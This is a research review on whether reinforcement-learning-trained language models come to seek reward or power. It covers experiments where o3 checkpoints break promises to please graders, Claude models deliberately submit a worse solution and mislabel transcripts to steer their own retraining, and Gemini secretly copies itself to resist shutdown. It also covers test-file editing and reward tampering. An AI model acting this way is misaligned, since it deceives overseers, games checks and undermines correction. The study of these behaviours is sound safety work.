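On standard benchmarks, RLVR typically does mainly make existing solutions more reliable. The results on combined skills contradict the stronger claim that, for any practical number of tries, the base model sets an upper bound on what training can achieve. The limit prediction holds only as a claim about the endpoint. Because it doesn't depend on the starting model, it is a poor guide to actual runs, in which the same reward left one model below 3 percent and took another to 50 percent.

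These conclusions come mostly from small and medium-sized models. Wen and colleagues noted in 2025 that the cost of RLVR had kept most studies to models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Sampling from a stronger base model yields at least an occasional success on more problems, so training could extend its abilities further than these experiments suggest.

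## Do instruction-following assistants try to maximize reward?

Automatic checkers, human raters and reward models grade an answer regardless of why the model wrote it. Training can therefore make an assistant good at earning high grades without determining whether it is trying to help the user or to get the grade. Two forecasts from 2022 predicted that sufficiently capable systems would try to get the grade.

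### The forecasts of 2022

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, imagined a company that uses human feedback on a wide variety of tasks to train a model called Alex. She assumed that the company would race ahead, that this method would be enough to produce a model able to do scientific research on its own, and that the company would take only basic safety measures. Her argument that Alex would come to pursue reward goes roughly like this:

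1. To automate research, including research on AI, Alex has to understand how people train and grade models like itself. Cotra calls this knowledge *situational awareness*.
2. Human graders make systematic mistakes. They like quick fixes, for example, and mark down true answers that they believe to be false.
3. In such cases, a model that deliberately tells graders what they want to hear earns more than an honest one.
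4. Training therefore pushes Alex toward "playing the training game", which means making its behavior look as good as possible and knowingly ignoring what the graders intend whenever that pays better.

Cotra argued that honesty could at best get Alex, her hypothetical model, as much reward as playing the training game, and only if Alex never met a training situation in which it could see that deception would get more. One of her examples is a model that the Catholic Church trains in the 1400s. If it discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding the fact. More thoughtful graders wouldn't solve the problem, because Alex would then have a reason to learn what those graders overlook.

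A month later, Ngo's *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022; later versions add Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann as co-authors) made a similar forecast. Ngo compared three kinds of goals that a model might learn: those the designers meant to reward, such as honesty; those tied to the supervision itself, such as maximizing the supervisor's score; and those useful almost anywhere, such as making money. He expected goals tied to supervision to be "reinforced more consistently than any other goals", because a model that has them never passes up a chance to earn more reward. A model that wants money might also seek reward, if it reasons that high scores now will lead people to deploy it later.

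Both forecasts start from what earns the most reward, but they also have to assume that training tends to find and keep the motive that earns reward most consistently. Cotra thought it dangerous to bet that training powerful enough to produce a transformative model would still favor honesty when deception reliably earned more reward. Ngo acknowledged in a footnote that goals learned early might persist, as old instincts do in humans.

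Chat assistants released in the following years mostly did what users asked, including on tasks unlike those in their training. That seemed to count against the forecasts, since nothing suggested that the assistants cared more about anyone's approval than about the request. Alex Turner, who had argued in 2022 that trained agents don't aim for reward, wrote in December 2025 that alignment now looked much easier than it had then. He was especially grateful for the discovery that training on instructions generalizes so widely.

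However, obedient assistants are weak evidence on this question, because Cotra and Ngo both predicted helpful assistants at this stage. Cotra expected basic safety training to make Alex behave well in everyday situations, as far as its developers could tell. Ngo expected honest and obedient goals to be the main influence on a model until it understood its own training.

### Why good behavior doesn't reveal the motive

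Suppose one assistant tries to help and another tries to get a high grade. On most questions the grader rewards helpful answers, so both assistants give one, say, 99 percent of the time. Because a helpful answer is equally likely from either assistant, an observer can't use these answers to tell which one she is talking to, however many she sees. She can learn more from a question on which the grader prefers a confident falsehood. If the helper answers it truthfully 90 percent of the time and the grade-seeker 10 percent, one truthful answer multiplies the odds that she is talking to the helper by 90/10, or nine.

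CoinRun posed the same problem until the researchers moved the coin. But a language model, unlike a CoinRun agent, can suspect that researchers have changed its situation to test it.

Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, ran into this difficulty when they used prompts that set a grader's preference against the users' preference (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. An observer who saw only its choice would have concluded that it cared about users.

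A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. At least 7 percent of transcripts must therefore contain an action aimed at the grader without any reasoning about it.

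Højmark and colleagues instead measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change. A *terminal* reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake, while an *instrumental* reward-seeker wants it as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from changing its goals. The measurement can't distinguish the two, because both adjust to what they think the grader rewards while one is present.

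### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The method changes what a model believes without mentioning the belief in the prompt. It works like this:

1. The researchers write descriptions of a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers *list comprehensions* (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer *for-loops*, which do the same job in more lines.
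2. A language model expands each side's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what the grader and the users prefer. They never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might then simply imitate that behavior.

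Let G be the grader, D the opposing party, f a feature such as comprehensions and ¬f its alternative. If R is the share of answers with feature f, the gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap is negative if the model sides with the users and zero if it ignores both parties.

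The test includes an opposing party because a simpler version, which gave the model documents about one party at a time, failed. The researchers tried that version on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model learned that European law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must want to comply and started writing them. A model that aims to please users could likewise infer that users share the grader's taste. Documents in which the two parties disagree prevent that inference.

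For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues replace each R with its log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)). On this scale, a rise from 95 to 97.4 percent, where there is little room to increase, counts as much as a rise from 50 to 67 percent, because both double the odds.

### More grader-following later in o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. They used three programming style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law that they expected to carry little weight. They retrained a copy of each checkpoint for every combination of style choice, pair of parties and direction, which made 36 copies per checkpoint and 144 in all. Each copy worked through 14 sets of programming tasks.

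Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps among those three stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's favor was clearest on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. On two other sets of tasks, it was smaller and appeared only for some pairs.

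The researchers also tested honesty, which matters more than which quotation marks a program uses. In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs that tool to complete its assignment. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

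| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that always followed the grader would score 100 and 0 percent, and one that always followed the leadership would score 0 and 100. The late checkpoint is fairly close to the first pattern. Believing that the grader rewards completion, rather than the opposite, multiplied its odds of breaking the promise by about 68. For the early checkpoint, the same change in belief only about doubled the odds.

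The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to break promises. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because all of them bring honesty to mind. In a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators, the gap between the two sets was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

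These results support the direction of change predicted in the 2022 forecasts. With more reinforcement learning, o3's behavior depended more on what it believed the grader wanted, even when that conflicted with what it believed the company's leaders wanted. The results test only part of Cotra's scenario, in which the company also trains its model to behave safely.

### How far to trust the measurement

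To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because that version's gaps had shifted toward the users from the original model's. Still, the sign of a gap can evidently mislead, and changes in the gap seem more reliable than its absolute size.

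A stricter check used two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organization, had trained. Redwood had rewarded them for passing programming tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader's preference about comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi. Redwood already had the impression that Kimi absorbed this training less. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

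Højmark and colleagues list several reasons for caution:

- The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the programming tasks were mostly short and simple.
- They had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no gap in a new model could just mean that the recipe didn't suit it.
- Training on the documents may change a model in other ways. They did not compare the models broadly before and after on unrelated prompts.
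- A more capable model might notice that someone had planted the belief, and hide its real preferences.

They also argue that differences between the documents, such as one party's being more believable, can bias the gap at a single checkpoint but can't explain a change between checkpoints. That seems slightly too strong, because a checkpoint with more experience of graders may also recall documents about graders more easily. In one transcript they print, the late checkpoint recalls the grader's preference about quotation marks but not the leadership's. A model whose reasoning is mostly about graders is reward-seeking by their definition, but it is less worrying than one that considers both parties and picks the grader. The more worrying kind appears in the promise task, where the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership condemns broken commitments, reasoned about how the grader would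 score it, and broke its promise.

### Did safety training remove the tendency?

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler experiment, in which the prompt contains a direct instruction about what to output and a hint that an odd number will earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, which had further training. This held across many wordings of the instructions.

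To get this imaginary reward, the late checkpoint even followed a hint written in a programming language notorious for being almost unreadable, which it decoded in its reasoning. It ignored the hint when the field was called "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just reacting to a conspicuous clue. Telling it that following the hint would be misaligned reduced the behavior but didn't end it. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt made an audit almost certain, and when the prompt included a threat of human review, it sometimes concluded that the threat was a bluff.

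In the comments on the post, one reader concluded that training for capability creates a drive toward reward, which safety training then removes or at least masks. Another commenter thought safety training had largely removed the drive rather than masked it. He argued that OpenAI had probably not trained o3 on tests like this one, so o3's restraint was unlikely to come only from having learned to recognize them.

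One of the researchers disagreed, replying that the released o3 still games tests in practice and that an earlier study of safety training had found that part of the improvement came from models recognizing alignment tests. When o3 ignores the hint, it often reasons at length about whether it is in an alignment test. But he hadn't yet run the experiment that would show whether this reasoning changes what o3 does.

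His evidence makes it unlikely that the tendency was completely removed, but it doesn't show how much remains. Planting opposite beliefs could help measure what remains, since it doesn't depend on a suspicious-looking prompt. But the published o3 comparison covers only checkpoints without safety training. For now, the claim that the released o3 tries to maximize reward lacks good support.

### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

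Evidence from another company comes from the *system cards* that Anthropic publishes about its models, which report on their abilities and safety. Højmark and colleagues summarize three cards from 2026:

- Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it. Anthropic also looked for signs of grader awareness in the model's *activations*, the numbers that a network computes internally as it works. It found them in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.
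- Claude Mythos Preview gained access to the correct answers for a task without permission. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that it could exploit from those it couldn't, and did so increasingly as training went on. When Anthropic altered the activations to weaken the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

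In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe the Opus and Fable findings as evidence of grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking. A model can know it is being graded and still do what the user wants. The experiment on Fable 5 comes closest to showing reward-seeking, because changing the model's representation of the grader affected its behavior. But altering activations can also disrupt a model generally, so the strength of this evidence depends on whether equally large changes unrelated to graders have a similar effect.

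METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents involved in the July attack on the company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked.

### Models that game tests and little else

If training on gameable tests produced a general desire for reward, that desire should also show up outside programming, and perhaps as other bad behavior. Yudelson and Ivanov looked for such effects in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a project supervised by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, the two open models from the validation above, on diverse programming tasks with exploitable scoring. It is unclear whether Højmark and colleagues tested these versions.

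Both models learned to reliably exploit the scoring. The gpt-oss model often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. It also replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, which is reward tampering in the strict sense. On tasks it had never seen, it cheated much more than the original model did, and it sometimes invented new exploits.

The researchers found essentially no other misalignment. They ran six tests from an earlier Anthropic study, covering behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Scores were close to zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training. They also tried to provoke misalignment by telling a model during training that exploiting the tests was completely unacceptable. The model briefly obeyed, then went back to cheating without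 mentioning the instruction, but it still didn't misbehave in other ways.

In the 2025 Anthropic study, gaming real programming environments led to broad misalignment in models that had first read documents about ways to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov's models instead discovered every way to cheat by trial and error. Yudelson and Ivanov think a model might learn from the documents to see cheating as a single trait of a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too narrow to have the same effect.

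Yudelson and Ivanov don't think their models learned a general drive for reward either. Such a drive should raise scores fairly evenly wherever a score can be gamed, but that didn't happen. In a maze task, for instance, the model could have searched the computer for the file that calculated its reward. It rarely did, though it exploited the file the few times it found it. Their best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them over honest attempts.

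This account is in tension with the claim by Højmark and colleagues that test-gaming training produces a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. The results conflict less than the interpretations do. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap only on programming tasks, which resemble the training, and a model could defer to graders on those tasks without looking for loopholes in a maze. Uneven scores are also ambiguous evidence about whether a model tries to maximize reward, because a model that did so but explored poorly would also score unevenly.

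### Turner's reassessment

In December 2025, Turner concluded that the spread of gaming among language models had not refuted his 2022 argument, which concerned agents that value the reward signal for its own sake. Writing the expected test results into a program is specification gaming, and an agent can learn to do this without valuing the signal, just as it can learn to solve the tests honestly. He thinks the term "reward hacking" caused much of the confusion because it covers both specification gaming and valuing reward for its own sake.

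He also thinks that a model's statements about reward prove little. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, repeating claims about AI systems from its pretraining data, or seeking reward as a means to something else. Only a model that valued reward in itself would contradict his argument.

As positive evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually trained a version of Claude toward modifying its own reward function. The model modified it in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is strong evidence that the model was not a reward maximizer, since a maximizer that understood the opportunity would have taken it nearly every time. It is weaker evidence about what longer or different training would produce.

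Turner overstates his case when he describes practically all the cheating seen by 2025 as specification gaming. In METR's example, a model replaced the function for telling the time, which is tampering. But his main point still holds, because a model can tamper with a scoring program out of habit or to make a task look finished.

Turner no longer endorses his 2022 argument and considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, mainly because of pretraining. He had reasoned that a desire for reward would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning, when an agent doesn't yet know what reward is. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about earning it. By Turner's own account of how training works, reinforcement learning can strengthen those thoughts when they lead to high scores. He also thinks models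 may have learned from their reading that smart AI systems always want reward, and come to act accordingly. And since models have turned out to be easier to steer than he expected, it would probably be easy to make one prioritize reward on purpose.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself turn a model into a reward optimizer, and he has published criteria for judging whether this prediction fails. He also maintains that reward isn't a trained system's goal by definition, and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals.

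The o3 results, published seven months later, fit his concession well but count less clearly against his prediction. A reward optimizer, as he defines it, would reliably choose reward even when that meant failing the task. In the promise task, the model that follows the grader still completes its task. The odd-number experiment comes closer to his definition, because following the hint means failing to do what the prompt asks. But the late checkpoint didn't follow the hint in every version of the prompt, and showing a reliable preference would take a much wider range of situations than a trivial request for a number.

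### Several motives that fit the same behavior

Suppose that a model does reliably follow the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons for expecting a desire for reward apply equally to several neighboring desires. It describes these possibilities, among others:

- A model may want high reward in the current episode. This is the classic reward-seeker.
- It may care only about the rewards that follow its current action. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is usual for language models, this leads to the same behavior.
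- It may want developers to choose it for deployment, whatever its reward.
- It may be a *schemer*, which wants deployment as a means to some long-term goal.
- It may have a patchwork of narrower motives that together happen to earn high reward.

All of these can score equally well in training, but Redwood gives one reason to think schemers are less likely than the others. A schemer must keep checking whether seeking reward still serves its long-term goal, and training might remove that extra reasoning because the answer during training is always yes.

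These motives should lead to different behavior if developers offered a model full control of its own reward on an isolated computer and honestly explained the situation. A classic reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers then decided not to release it. A schemer or a model that wants deployment should decline. Redwood calls such offers "honest tests" and expects classic reward-seekers to be noticeable, at least at first. But a model may not believe the offer. If developers respond to a failed test by training the model not to accept, they may teach it to distrust such offers, or replace a reward-seeker with a model that wants deployment and is harder to detect.

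Researchers have disagreed about which motive the late o3 checkpoint had. In the discussion of the odd-number experiment, a commenter argued that only something close to a classic reward-seeker would follow such an obvious hint, since a schemer would see that it was exposing itself for almost no gain. The researcher who had doubted the effect of safety training replied that the checkpoint had been trained only for capability, so nothing had yet taught it that looking misaligned could hurt it. He added that a schemer might reason, perhaps correctly, that developers wouldn't carry out expensive retraining over a toy problem. He concluded that nobody can currently tell whether the checkpoint sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. But he doubted that it was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it couldn't yet carry out long tasks.

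## Do trained agents seek power as optimal policies do?

The prediction that an agent will seize control of its own reward is a special case of a wider one, that capable agents will gather power whatever their goals are. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives an intelligent system reasons to keep itself running, acquire resources and protect its goals from change. For example, a robot whose goal is clean floors can't clean them after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on, and so do robots with most other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this *instrumental convergence*, because agents with different ends would converge on the same means.

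### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of this idea into a theorem. They asked what share of all possible reward functions lead an optimal policy to keep its options open.

Suppose a robot stands in front of two buttons. The first shuts it down, and the second lets it choose one of three rooms to stay in forever. Shutdown and the three rooms are the four possible end states, and each can carry any reward. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore optimal for one reward function in four, for any continuous distribution.

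We can get the same answer without probabilities by rearranging fixed rewards. The first row below is a reward function that favors shutdown, and each later row swaps shutdown's reward with one room's.

| Reward function | Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Room C | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Shutdown |
| Swap with A | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Room A |
| Swap with B | 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Room B |
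| Swap with C | 0 | 5 | 3 | 10 | Room C |

Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. Six of these arrangements give shutdown the reward of 10, and swapping that 10 with each of the other three rewards in turn produces the other 18.

The general theorem requires a symmetry in the environment. Roughly, the end states available after one action must include a relabeled copy of those available after another. The action with the larger set of end states is then optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function, leaving out ties. This is what "most reward functions" means in the theorem, which applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future.

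With a shorter horizon, the tendency weakens. Suppose the robot spends one step in a hallway before it enters a room, and that the rewards for the hallway and all four end states are uniform between 0 and 1. With discount factor γ, shutdown is then optimal with probability

1/2 − γ/4

This is one half if only the next step counts, 27.5 percent for γ = 0.9, and close to one quarter for γ close to 1.

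Turner and colleagues also define power, as the average return that an optimal policy could earn from a state over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best achievable return from state s under a randomly drawn reward function R. The formula subtracts the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescales the rest. With uniform rewards, the hallway has a power of 0.75, the expected maximum of three draws, while shutdown has a power of 0.5.

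It isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek power. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because going to the more powerful state is usually a detour.

The theorem is also less specific to shutdown than its title suggests. By the same reasoning, an optimal robot tends not to stay forever in the exact center of a room, because the center is one place among many. Shutdown differs in that the robot can't leave it, so a robot that prefers to end up elsewhere has to avoid it altogether.

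### From useful to pursued

The theorem is about optimal policies for rewards that nobody chose. Engineers train a system on one reward function, which they hope leads to good behavior, and the resulting network may be far from optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. If the designers of the robot with two buttons give shutdown the highest reward, the optimal policy presses the first button, and the other 18 arrangements are irrelevant.

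In his May 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Alex Turner nevertheless concluded from this work that most agent goals conflict with ours, so an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". He also predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two claims that this inference conflates. The first is that power would help an agent reach its goals, and the second is that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments for catastrophe depend on a third, even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently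 disempowering humanity.

This is a good objection to reasoning about single goals. It is weaker against the theorem, because a reward function can already include a penalty for robbing banks. The objection shows that such penalties matter, and that counting all reward functions equally gives no special weight to the ones that contain them.

Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand morality too well to misread instructions disastrously. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it would act when it has tools and a conflict with its operator.

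### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, tried to extend the counting argument from optimal policies to real ones. They noticed that the argument barely depends on optimality. A robot that always picks the end state with the *lowest* reward also avoids shutdown for three quarters of reward functions.

The argument works only if changing the reward function redirects the choice. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-making procedure *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, for every reward function that makes it choose A, some rearrangement of the rewards makes it choose B. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same reward function twice, then at least n times as many reward functions lead to B as to A. For the robot, n = 3. The result does not apply to a robot that presses the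 shutdown button whatever the rewards, because that robot is not retargetable.

For a trained system, the procedure is the whole training process, which takes a reward function and produces a network. Whether training is retargetable depends heavily on how well the algorithm explores. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with many rooms and few rewards. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so rewards placed in other rooms could not affect what it learned. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far better, can probably be redirected to other rooms.

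They infer from this that sufficiently advanced training will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward, because better training methods can teach a wider range of tasks and are therefore more retargetable. They label part of this argument speculation, including the step where different rewards give an agent different internal goals.

The result also depends on whether reward functions are defined over outcomes or actions. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If rewards depend on where the player ends up, most reward functions favor climbing down. If they depend on the first action, four in five favor a different action, and the player dies. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying but also less useful in practice, which seems right, since people mostly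 train systems to achieve outcomes. But training on a chat assistant's answers often rewards its behavior as well as the outcomes, so counting reward functions over outcomes may not be the relevant measure.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, took a different route, which allows for a reward that designers chose. Their argument goes like this:

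1. Training gives the agent a goal, which works like a reward function but may differ from the one used in training.
2. The goal fits the training data, in the sense that the agent's behavior in training was optimal for it. Many goals do, because the data don't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited.
3. The agent then enters a new state from which it can't reach any state it knows. One action there shuts it down. The others lead to states it can visit again and again.
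4. If shutdown is optimal for some goal, swapping the reward of shutdown with that of a repeatable state makes shutdown suboptimal. The swap changes nothing about behavior in training, so the new goal fits the data equally well.
5. With n such repeatable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the data lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

That is 75 percent with three repeatable states and 99 percent with 99. A state counts toward n only if the agent is patient enough that its discounted number of visits to the state exceeds 1. If the agent first reaches a charging station on the third step and returns every five steps, that number is γ²/(1 − γ⁵), which is 1.98 for γ = 0.9 but only 0.26 for γ = 0.5.

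Krakovna and Kramar's argument depends heavily on two of their stated assumptions. One is that rewards are never negative. In their model, an agent gets a reward only once for shutting down but can keep getting rewards while it survives, so this assumption favors survival. If an agent loses a point at every step, it may do better by ending the episode. The smaller models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on the island gridworld learned to walk into the water, apparently for this reason.

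The other assumption is that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit the data. Results from CoinRun, which Krakovna and Kramar use as an example, suggest otherwise. When the coin was moved, a randomly picked goal could have sent the agents anywhere in the level, but they often ran to the right-hand end, as they had in training.

### Turner's doubts about his own theorems

Two months after finishing his dissertation, Turner published his argument that reward isn't what trained agents aim for. He later judged that the paper on optimal policies had made the mistake of treating reward as their aim, and that the paper on retargetability had made it to a lesser degree.

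By March 2024 he had gone further. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) argues against inferring "training will produce a network with property X" from "most possible networks have property X", and he describes his own two theorem papers as irrelevant counting arguments. His counterexample, taken from an essay by other critics, is a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all functions that get those 992 right fail on the rest, so someone counting functions would predict that the network would only memorize its examples, but it generalized to new problems.

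This is a strong reply to any argument that assumes a goal is picked at random, including Krakovna and Kramar's. It doesn't refute Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which compares the results of training on different rewards and doesn't assume that training picks among networks at random. But their count doesn't show which rewards people will use. Counting is safe in the two-button case only because we stipulated that the rewards were random.

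### MACHIAVELLI and the 2025 comparison

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, released in 2023, contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes. A language model labeled the scenes for gains in power, harm to others and ethical violations, so software can score any path through a game relative to the path of an agent choosing at random. The benchmark's creators tested agents trained by reinforcement learning to collect the games' points, and agents based on language models such as GPT-4. They reported some tension between earning reward and behaving ethically, and found that steering the language models could reduce the harm.

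If an agent trained on the points seeks more power than the random agent, reward is the natural explanation, since both play the same games. But the games' writers may have put points where the hero gains money or influence, so the agent could be collecting power because it earns points directly, rather than as a means to something else. A better control would retrain the agent with the points shuffled among each game's scenes, since the theorem describes that kind of rearrangement. GPT-4 had never trained on these points, so its choices must come from its earlier training and the prompt. Its pretraining text surely included many stories in which ambitious characters win.

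*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback. Its hypothesis was that the first group would show more instrumental behavior, and its initial experiments found cases such as a model that pursued copying itself after being told to make money. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reward, because training on human feedback also maximizes a reward, o1 received more than one kind of training, and the models differ in ability and training data. A more capable model may also write a more elaborate plan because the prompt gives it an ambitious goal. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run would be much more informative.

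### Anthropic's case studies of 2026

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have looked for such behavior in realistic simulations of office work. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had one model act as the agent while another played its human colleagues and software tools. Several of their cases involve fraud or leaks and have little to do with power, but one is close to the theorem's shutdown choice. In that case, Gemini 3.1 Pro was instructed to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began to do so, the model first copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make further copies. When told to remove the backup, it deleted the visible request and made a secret copy.

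A single transcript can't show how often this happens, but the researchers measured rates in another scenario, in which an AI company is about to run an experiment that the agent has objected to on AI welfare grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. The other eleven models each interfered openly in 2 to 13 of 20 runs, and only Kimi K2.6 concealed anything, in one run. Gemini also suspected a test in 12 runs, more often than any other model.

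Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so they warn against ranking models by these rates. The search also makes the prompt a likely cause of the behavior. In the sabotage scenario, the agent reads a history of messages in which it has already protested and lost, and resistance is a natural way to continue as that character. Imitation could explain the backup too, since machines that refuse to be switched off are common in fiction. Reward could have contributed if the models learned in training to overcome whatever stopped them from finishing a task, but the transcripts can't show whether they did.

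One experiment better separates these explanations. Claude models had to label transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an operator's instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 percent of the time. When the prompt said instead that the label "compliant" would be used this way, the rate fell to 3.3 percent. The transcripts were the same, so the model was choosing labels partly for their effect on future training. This resembles the behavior Omohundro predicted, in which agents protect their goals.

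The wording of the task still mattered a great deal. With a stricter definition of compliance, Opus 4.8 labeled 92.2 percent of the transcripts correctly even under the first consequence. Protecting a particular value is also different from keeping options open for any goal. Under the same conditions in which Opus mislabeled 74.4 percent of the transcripts, GPT-5.5 mislabeled 11.1 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1 percent. If instrumental convergence is right, GPT-5.5 and Gemini should be just as willing to protect their own values, but nobody has run a comparable test on them, because the researchers selected refusals that Claude models tend to care about.

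### What a direct test would look like

The theorem compares many reward functions in one environment. These studies observe agents whose training rewards are fixed and mostly unknown to outsiders, so their rates can't be compared with the three-in-four figure from the example of the robot with two buttons. A high or low rate might reflect how well one reward function was chosen.

For a direct test, researchers could train many agents from the same starting network, each on a different rearrangement of the same rewards, and count how many avoid shutdown. With one, three or nine alternatives to shutdown, the predicted shares of agents that avoid it are 50, 75 and 90 percent. Researchers could repeat the count at several checkpoints, and with weaker and stronger exploration, to test Turner and Tadepalli's claim that better training brings agents closer to these shares. To test Krakovna and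 Kramar's claim, they would leave shutdown out of training and offer it afterward in an unfamiliar part of the environment.

With language models, the end states would need neutral names, assigned at random. Otherwise a model might avoid an option called "shutdown" because of text it was trained on. The untrained network's choices would provide a baseline, since a network that already favors one button may continue to favor it under any reward.

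Small environments may be a poor place to look for power-seeking. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, and that instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An experiment could safely give an agent that opportunity only in a simulation.

Even a clear result of 75 percent would describe only random rewards. To learn about the rewards companies use, someone would have to examine a sample of real training environments and count those in which an agent gets more reward by resisting shutdown or acquiring resources it doesn't need.

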